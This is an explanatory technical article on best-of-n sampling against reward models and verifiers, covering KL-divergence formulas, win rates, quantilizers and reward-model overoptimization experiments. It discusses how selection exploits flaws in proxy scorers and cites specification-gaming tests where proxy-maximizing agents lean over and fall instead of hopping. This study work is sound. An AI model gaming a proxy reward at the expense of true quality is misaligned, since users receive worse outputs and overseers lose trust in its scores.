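# Best-of-n sampling against reward models and verifiers

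## What best-of-n selection is and what it needs

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. A program draws several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns only the answer with the highest score. The number of answers drawn per prompt is n, and researchers have used values from 4 to 60,000.

Names for best-of-n vary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms for it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method that generates and scores answers in the same way, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-n omits the fine-tuning, so it leaves the model unchanged.

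Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the procedure as a five-line algorithm. It comes down to three operations:

1. Draw n answers independently from the reference policy, which is the unmodified model.
2. Compute a proxy score for each answer, usually with a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy score and discard the rest.

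The proxy score stands in for the true score, which is how good an answer is by the standard one cares about, such as correctness or careful human judgement. Selection uses a proxy because the true score isn't available at that point. Even in research, true scores are expensive to collect, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges in their experiments.

The draws also have to differ. Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at temperature zero a model would give essentially the same answer n times. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range for best-of-n sampling.

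### One prompt, five answers

Suppose the prompt is "A shirt costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" The right answer is 100 dollars. The model gives the five answers below, in this order, and the scorer scores tidy explanations too highly. The numbers are invented.

| Draw | Answer | Proxy score | True score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 dollars, no working | −0.3 | 0 |
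| 2 | 100 dollars, no working | 0.2 | 7 |
| 3 | 100 dollars, two lines of correct working | 1.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 64 dollars, no working | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 dollars, a long, neat explanation that adds 20 percent to 80 | 2.1 | 1 |

Best-of-5 returns draw 5, which is wrong. Its true score is 1, while a random pick from the five would average 3.6. With n = 3 or n = 4, the same program would have returned draw 3, the best answer in the table. As n goes from 1 to 5, the proxy score of the returned answer never falls, but its true score goes 0, 7, 10, 10, 1. A single prompt can't show what happens on average, but when the average true score over many prompts starts to fall like this while the proxy score keeps rising, researchers call it overoptimization.

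The scorer is at fault here, since the sample contained correct answers. Coverage, also written pass@n, is the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. If a single answer is right with probability a, coverage on that prompt is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A model that gets the shirt question right 40 percent of the time has a coverage of 0.92 with five answers.

In practice, one estimates coverage from a pool of answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) draws many answers per problem, counts the correct ones, and calculates the share of all possible n-answer subsets that contain at least one correct answer. If c of the M answers in the pool are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(M − c, n)/C(M, n), where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. In the table, M = 5 and c = 2, so the estimate for n = 2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

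Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, is the most that any selection rule can achieve, and real selectors can fall far short of it. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style word problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. When they selected one answer per problem, by majority vote or with reward models, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent, or about one more problem solved.

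Selection can only change the outcome on prompts where the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, so some evaluations use only those prompts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors at n = 32 on 3,483 such prompts from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 472 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. This is a fair way to compare selectors, but the accuracy figures do not apply to the full benchmarks, where the sampled answers to many prompts are all right or all wrong.

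### Reward models and verifiers

A reward model gives graded scores. The usual way to train one is to show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and fit the model so that the gap between its two scores predicts their choice. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a gap of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a human labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. On that scale, draw 5's half-point lead over draw 3 predicts that labelers would choose draw 5, the wrong answer, about 62 percent of the time. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change which answer wins.

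A verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Unit tests do this for code, and a proof checker such as Lean does it for formal mathematics. For the shirt question, a verifier could take 20 percent off the proposed price and check whether the result is 80 dollars. It would accept draws 2 and 3 and reject the others. Few verifiers are that accurate. A test suite with too few tests passes some broken programs, and an overly strict one fails some good ones. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

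A language model asked to judge answers can fill either role, depending on the instructions it is given. In one method that *V₁* (2026) tests, the model rates each solution from 1 to 10 and the highest rating wins, which makes the judge a graded scorer. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), on competitive programming, has a model judge each of its own candidate programs several times and submits the one with the highest score. Majority voting takes less compute and works for mathematics, where many samples end in the same number, but it works less well for programs because they have no single final answer to count.

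The two kinds of scorer can also be used together. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a setup where a reward model ranks the candidates before a pass-or-fail check, which takes up to 30 times the resources of scoring.

### Three ways to pick

With a reward model, the natural rule is to choose the answer with the highest score. A verifier doesn't rank the answers it accepts, so they tie. Two common ways to break the tie are to draw and check all n answers and choose at random among the accepted ones, or to draw and check one answer at a time and stop at the first acceptance.

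Since the draws are independent, these two rules return answers from the same distribution, the reference policy restricted to answers that the verifier accepts. Stopping early takes fewer draws on average. If the verifier accepts 40 percent of answers and the limit is five draws, it takes 2.3 on average, while the random choice always takes five. Under either rule, no answer passes 8 percent of the time, and the system must then decline to answer or fall back on something else.

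The choice between scores and acceptances matters more. Under the highest-score rule, any extra draw can replace the current winner, so raising n increasingly favours the answers the scorer rates highest, including those it overrates. Under the two acceptance rules, extra draws only make it more likely that at least one answer passes. For a given prompt, an accepted answer is as likely to be correct at n = 10 as at n = 1,000, and accuracy levels off at a precision ceiling that depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers.

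### Why selection counts as optimization

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers the user receives. If all the answers the reference policy might give are ranked by proxy score, a single draw has a one percent chance of landing in the top one percent. Best-of-64 returns a top-one-percent answer whenever at least one of its 64 draws lands there, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47 percent. With a different reward model, a different set of answers would get the same boost, even though the prompt and weights are the same. Nakano and colleagues accordingly present best-of-n as "an alternative method of optimizing against the reward model", next to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n still cannot return an answer that the reference policy would never have produced.

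The standard measure of how far selection has moved the output is the KL divergence. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and q(y) for the probability that y comes out after selection. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log[ q(y) / p(y) ],

with the sum running over all possible answers. In words, take each answer that selection returns, ask how many times likelier selection made it, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if selection changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, if no two answers tie, the divergence depends on n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats at n = 64.

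### From side tool to main method

Best-of-n entered human feedback research as something of a convenience. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning. They also sampled n summaries from their supervised model at temperature 0.7, with n between 8 and 512, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They called this "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Human labelers compared the selected summaries with others, and those comparisons became training data for later reward models.

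Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n selection to test how well metrics hold up under strong selection. A good metric should still pick good summaries when n is large. They ran selection up to n = 2,048 with several reward models and with ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, human-judged quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

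A year later WebGPT made best-of-n the main method. WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and answered questions with references. Nakano and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, and then optimized against that reward model using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. With the largest model, labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only model 68 percent of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the same baseline 58 percent of the time. These figures don't compare the two methods directly, and best-of-64 had 64 attempts at every question where the reinforcement learning model had one. Extra attempts help a lot in a browsing task because the system can visit many more websites and evaluate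 afterwards which visits were useful. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n selection gained little, and the final WebGPT systems did not use it.

### What laboratories select with now

Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use techniques related to best-of-n. Laboratories also use selection when they report benchmark results, and sometimes publish the details.

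Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model scored 77.2 percent averaged over ten trials without extra computation at test time, and 82.0 percent with a pipeline that uses both kinds of scorer in sequence. The pipeline makes several attempts in parallel, discards every patch that breaks the regression tests visible in the repository, and has an internal scoring model choose among the rest. The difference between the scores is 24 of the 500 issues. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or describe the scoring model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from sampling and how much from a good selector. In *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, Interconnects had already objected to a similar pair of scores for the earlier Claude 4 models because users had no access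 to the version behind the higher score.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) give a more open account in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, which describes the NVIDIA system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Three versions of one model write 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Two of the versions then judge every proof eight times each, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. Each version stops generating once it has an accepted proof, which leaves at most three finalists. A separate panel grades each finalist 48 times, and the system submits the one with the highest average. If no proof is accepted, the system revises its most promising proofs using the judges' criticisms and tries again, for up to eight rounds, so this is more than plain best-of-n.

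Acceptance must be unanimous because it ends the search, so a bad proof accepted by mistake becomes the final result. A proof rejected by mistake stays in the pool for revision, so the error only delays the search.

Even so, the final selection could be no better than the judges. Official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier had estimated a total of roughly 32, which was too high only because it overscored those two problems. Moshkov and colleagues later had a jury of models from three other companies grade the proofs, and the jury also gave a total of about 32 because it overscored the same two problems.

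## Calculating how far selection moves the model

The KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from a three-step derivation, which also shows when the formula goes wrong.

### Deriving the formula

Since only the order of the scores matters, we can replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90 percent of the model's answers to that prompt. Suppose for now that the model never gives the same answer twice and that no two answers tie. The quantile of a single random answer is then uniform between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 throughout, so it is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9.

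The largest of n quantiles falls below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The density for a single draw is 1, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, an answer at the top becomes four times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that selection returns:

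KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du.

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Selection makes an answer more likely only where the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ exceeds 1, which happens only near the top of the ranking. The table gives the size of that region.

| n | KL (nats) | Share of answers that become more likely |
|---|---|---|
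| 2 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.018% |

Once n is large, each doubling adds just under 0.7 nats. Best-of-n is therefore cheap for small movements and very expensive for large ones.

*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, gives an intuitive check on the result. If a program samples until an answer lands in some chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's probability. Best-of-n is similar to sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of log n. The true figure is almost one nat lower because best-of-n is less strict, and for large n the winner lies outside the top 1/n about 37 percent of the time.

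KL divergence is not symmetric, and the usual direction averages over the answers that selection returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also gives the other direction, which averages over the reference policy's answers and equals n − 1 − log n. At n = 64 that is about 59 nats instead of 3.17. The difference comes from the low-scoring answers, which best-of-64 almost never returns and which therefore add little to the usual direction.

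### When the formula overstates the movement

Real models produce duplicate responses, particularly to short questions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as an equality.

The reason is visible on the quantile line. An answer with probability p(y) occupies a stretch of width p(y). The derivation above favours the upper end of that stretch over the lower end and counts the tilt as movement. But every point on the stretch is the same answer, so the tilt makes no difference to what the user receives. Without it, and still assuming that different answers get different scores, the exact probability that best-of-n returns y is

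q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

Beirami and colleagues show how large the error can get, using a model that answers yes or no with equal probability and a scorer that rates yes higher. Best-of-n returns no only if all n draws are no, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true KL is log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). Selection can at most double the probability of yes, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula passes that value at n = 5 and keeps growing. The last column below is an estimate, explained in the next part.

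| n | Formula | True KL | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The formula's accuracy depends on how often answers repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2n(n − 1) · Σ p(y)². The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer, so this bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n answers. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1.

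With δ at one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats at n = 64 and at most 2 nats at n = 1,000, where 2 nats is a third of the formula's value. Long answers are usually far less likely than one in a million, so the formula is generally safe for essays, proofs and programs. For example, if the model gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer has a probability of about two in ten billion.

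Beirami and colleagues tested four everyday prompts on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scoring each answer by the model's own log-probability. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as the factual question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. They saw similar trends when the score rewarded brevity instead.

How far selection moves the model also depends on what counts as a distinct answer. The formula gives the movement of the distribution over texts, so on the shirt question, five solutions that reach 100 dollars in different words count as five different answers. The distribution over final numbers moves much less. If the model gets the number right 40 percent of the time and selection always picks a correct solution, the split between right and wrong moves by log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, however large n is.

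Published curves that plot reward against the formula may overstate how far best-of-n has moved the model, but they never understate it. Later theory has adopted the correction. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites the formula as an inequality.

### Estimating the divergence when answers repeat

The exact KL requires the probability and rank of every possible answer, which nobody has for a language model. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only the reference policy's probability for the answer that selection returned. Call it ε, and let m = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that none of the n draws gives that answer. The estimate is

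m · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − m) · log[(1 − m)/ε].

The first term applies the smooth derivation to every answer that scores below the returned one, and the second treats the returned answer as the highest-scoring one the model can give. When ε is much smaller than 1/n, the estimate reduces to the ordinary formula. When the returned answer is likely to appear many times among the n draws, the estimate approaches log(1/ε), which is the KL divergence from the original model of a policy that always returns that answer.

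To use the estimate, one runs best-of-n on a set of prompts, looks up ε for each selected answer, and averages the results. The probabilities must come from the distribution the program actually sampled, including its temperature. The estimate always lies between zero and the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases.

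A rare top answer makes the estimate noisy, because the estimate from a single run depends heavily on whether that answer came up. One test distribution has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, selection nearly always returns the second-best answer, and the true KL is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The best answer starts to appear regularly only when n reaches the thousands, and the KL then climbs towards 9.2.

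The formula is good enough for long, varied answers, and a quick count of duplicates in the sample will show whether the answers are varied enough. The estimator is worth the extra work for short answers, low temperatures and very large n. It can't be used when a provider hides the model's probabilities, but the formula still gives an upper limit on how far selection moves the model.

Soft best-of-n is a randomized version of the method that draws n answers as usual but picks one at random, with weights that increase with the score. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) estimate its KL as log n minus the entropy of those weights, which requires no answer probabilities. They prove that the estimate's average is never below the true KL, and that it exceeds the KL of the distribution that soft best-of-n approaches as n grows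 by less than log 2. The estimator doesn't help with ordinary best-of-n, where all the weight falls on one answer, so the entropy is zero and the estimate is log n.

### How often the selected answer wins

Another common summary is the win rate, the probability that the selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. The comparison uses n + 1 draws, n for best-of-n and one for the fresh answer. If there are no ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80 percent at n = 4 and 98.5 percent at n = 64.

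Beirami and colleagues prove that the win-rate formula, like the KL formula, is an upper bound. In the yes-or-no example, the win rate never passes 75 percent because half of the opponent's draws are also yes, which results in a tie. Repetition causes less error in the win-rate formula than in the KL formula, since the win-rate error is at most (n − 1)δ/2. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in a million, the win rate is off by at most 0.0005, while the KL could be off by as much as 2 nats.

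Best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate that any reweighting of the reference policy can achieve at the same KL divergence. But this win rate is measured with the same scorer used to select the samples, so it is guaranteed to be high even if the scorer is useless.

### No output becomes more than n times as likely

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-n is at most n times as likely as a single draw to return an output from any given set, such as all answers that contain a certain security flaw. This limit holds even when answers repeat, scores tie, or the scorer is malicious, because best-of-n can return an output from the set only if at least one of the n draws is in it. If a single draw is in the set with probability P, the probability that at least one of n draws is in it is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which is at most nP.

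With n = 1,000, best-of-n sampling can make an output at most 1,000 times more likely, so an output that the reference policy gives once in a million times can reach at most about one in a thousand. It gets close to that limit only if the scorer ranks it at the top, because it is then selected whenever it appears. If it is at the 99.9th percentile of the proxy score, it becomes only about 370 times more likely. At the 99th percentile it becomes about 23 times less likely, because at least one of the other draws will almost certainly score higher.

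The KL figure alone gives much weaker protection. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.91 nats. A different policy with the same KL could return the one-in-a-million output 48 percent of the time, by moving almost half of its probability onto that output and keeping the other outputs in proportion. This is possible because KL limits only an average, which still allows a very large increase in the probability of a single output. Best-of-n can't produce such an increase, because it can only return an answer it has drawn.

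The same limit applies to every method that only chooses among n reference samples, however good its scorer. It also sets a minimum n for reaching a particular target distribution. If the target makes some answers 10,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, and those answers carry most of the target's probability, then 1,000 draws can't reproduce it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a result of this kind by Block and Polyanskiy.

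The n-fold limit applies to one selection among complete answers. Some systems instead generate n versions of the next block of text, keep the best, and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL bound then grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The limits on probability multiply, so ten rounds of best-of-4 could make a particular text up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The same limits apply to an agent that uses best-of-n at every step of a long task.

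### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor studied the same kind of limit before best-of-n became common in language models. In 2016 she presented the quantilizer, an agent that starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, and ranks them by a proxy for what its designers want. It then picks at random from the top fraction q. She meant it as a safer alternative to an agent that picks the highest-scoring action, which might be a strange one that exploits a mistake in the proxy.

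A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formal definition and a short proof. So if each action carries a hidden, non-negative harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives examples in which the limit is 10 times the base harm for the top 10 percent and 100 times for the top 1 percent. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

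A quantilizer with q = 1/10 and best-of-10 sampling both multiply an answer's probability by at most 10. The quantilizer applies the full factor of 10 to every answer in the top tenth and drops the rest. Best-of-10 reaches that factor only at the very top, and it returns an answer from below the top tenth about 35 percent of the time.

| | Best-of-10 | Random choice from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
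| Largest increase in probability | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| KL (nats) | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Win rate by the proxy | 91% | 95% |

*When to use quantilization* explains, in its account of Taylor's theorems, that no method gets a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer for a given limit on how many times more likely any answer can become. For a given KL, however, best-of-n does slightly better. A quantilizer with the same KL as best-of-64 would sample from the top 4.2 percent of answers. Its win rate would be 97.9 percent rather than 98.5, but it would make no answer more than 24 times as likely, while best-of-64 can make an answer up to 64 times as likely. Which method is more cautious therefore depends on whether the concern is average movement or rare disasters.

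One way to run a quantilizer on a language model is to set a score threshold and sample until an answer reaches it. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure, which they call "rewind-and-repeat". If a fraction w of answers reaches the threshold, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average and has a KL of log(1/w). When w is unknown, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL, where M is the number of draws. The estimate is zero if the first draw passes. Sampling until a verifier accepts works the same way, with the acceptance rate as w. A verifier that accepts 40 percent of answers gives a KL of 0.92 nats, whatever the limit on draws.

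The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If the reference policy already causes serious harm once in a thousand answers, a 64-fold limit allows it in up to 6.4 percent of them. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey adds that the guarantee holds even if the proxy badly overrates actions, provided there is a limit to how much it can underrate them. If hidden errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

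Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games whose scores he had altered so that the proxy rewarded the wrong thing. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of hopping forward, and agents that maximized the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers, which imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, beat the maximizing agents on the true score in all three games. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations in the hopping game. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee limiting the damage from a bad proxy applied.

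### Movement and improvement

Best-of-64 with an excellent reward model has a KL of 3.17 nats. Multiplying all the scores by −1 would make it return the worst of the 64 answers, but the KL would be the same. The KL would also be the same if the score were a hash of each answer's text, unrelated to quality, although the selected answers would then be no better on average than random ones.

KL limits how much the average true score can change. For a score between 0 and some maximum R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of R·√(KL/2) on how much the average can rise. The underlying inequality applies equally to a fall. The bound is of little use beyond small n, because the KL formula passes 2 nats at n = 20 and the bound then exceeds R, the most the average could change anyway.

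Only true scores can show whether moving the model helped. A best-of-64 system should beat its reference policy about 98.5 percent of the time when its own reward model scores the answers, but human labelers in the WebGPT experiments preferred the best-of-64 answers 68 percent of the time.

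## Measuring true quality as n grows

The average proxy score always rises with n, since adding answers to a sample can only raise its maximum. The true score may rise or fall. Researchers therefore measure it at many values of n and plot a curve, which shows how much each increase in n helps and whether quality eventually falls.

### One pool of answers for every n

A straightforward way to measure best-of-64 is to draw 64 answers, select one, record its true score, and repeat until the average settles. Nakano and colleagues point out that this is wasteful, because each repetition uses 64 answers that don't help with any other value of n. An appendix to their WebGPT paper describes a better method, which later studies have adopted.

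For each prompt, evaluators draw one pool of M answers, with M at least as large as the largest n of interest, and give every answer a proxy score and a true score. Any group of n answers from the pool is a possible run of best-of-n, so the average true score of the selected answers over all such groups is an unbiased estimate of best-of-n's expected true score.

There is no need to list the groups. Sort the pool by proxy score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank M (highest). The answer at rank i wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(M, n) groups. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the true scores, in which the answer at rank i has the weight

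C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n).

Here is an invented pool of four answers, in which the scorer overrates the answer it likes best.

| Rank | Proxy score | True score | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

Four answers form six pairs. The top-ranked answer wins three of them, the second wins two, and the third wins one. The expected true score at n = 2 is (5 + 2 · 9 + 3 · 4)/6, or 5.83. The same calculation gives 5 at n = 1, 5.25 at n = 3 and 4 at n = 4, so true quality rises and then falls. Weighting the proxy scores the same way gives 0.95, 1.48, 1.80 and 2.00 for n = 1 to 4, so the expected proxy score rises throughout.

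The estimate is least reliable at the largest values of n. The top-ranked answer has a weight of n/M, so when n equals the pool size M, the result depends on a single answer per prompt. A reliable estimate there requires a pool several times larger than the largest n, or a great many prompts.

If true scores are expensive, the weights also show which answers are most worth scoring. With a pool of 1,000 answers and n = 64, the 100 top-ranked answers carry more than 99.8 percent of the weight. Having people carefully judge only those 100 would give nearly the same estimate as having them judge all 1,000.

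For problems with a known solution, the true score can come from an answer key. WebGPT's long answers had no key, and human judgements were noisy and expensive, so Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model trained on a separate part of the comparison data. Its scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

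### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues took the idea of a stand-in judge further by defining quality as a reward model's score, rather than using the model to approximate human preferences. This let them measure any answer's true score with almost no effort.

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back 10 percent of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing.

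They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000, leaving out two even smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance. Finally, they ran best-of-n against each proxy and used the pool method to calculate the proxy and gold scores at each n. They shifted the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a variance of one.

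Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose with n and later fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the distribution, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The first, α, is the initial slope, or how much quality the first small movement buys. The second, β, is how quickly that benefit wears off.

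Setting the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. Substituting that value into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. In one caption, Gao and colleagues give the maximum gold score as α/2β, but that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and, by the KL formula, an n of about 147. The peak height is 1, so the selected answers are on average one standard deviation better than unselected ones.

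| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, sampling four answers gives almost two thirds of the possible gain, and the gain stays within 5 percent of its peak from n = 64 to n = 1,000, so finding the exact peak is difficult and seldom helps much. A curve measured only up to n = 64 would appear to level off and would not show the later decline. If α is zero or negative, the formula peaks at n = 1, which is then the best choice.

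Many formulas can fit a curve that rises and falls, so Gao and colleagues tested whether theirs could predict gold scores at larger n. They chose and fitted the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores rose almost linearly with d, but not closely enough for a linear fit to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also made gold scores rise and then fall, but the curve followed a different formula.

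### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. Because these changes were smooth, Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size.

The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, and selecting with them brought little improvement. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

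Proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had an average validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better answers. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

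They found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to that question with newer models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts, with a pool of 8,192 answers per prompt. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any n up to 8,192.

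That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, too close to tell which fits better. A straight line explained only 57.1 percent. Under either logarithmic form, each tenfold increase in data adds no more than the previous one did. The pattern held, with a looser fit, when realistic added noise reversed a third of the labels.

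Aouad and colleagues also derive this growth from a simplified mathematical model, in which the optimal KL increases with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the KL of best-of-n is close to log n, the optimal n would grow roughly tenfold with ten times as much data. In their experiment, however, they added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from the wider range of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

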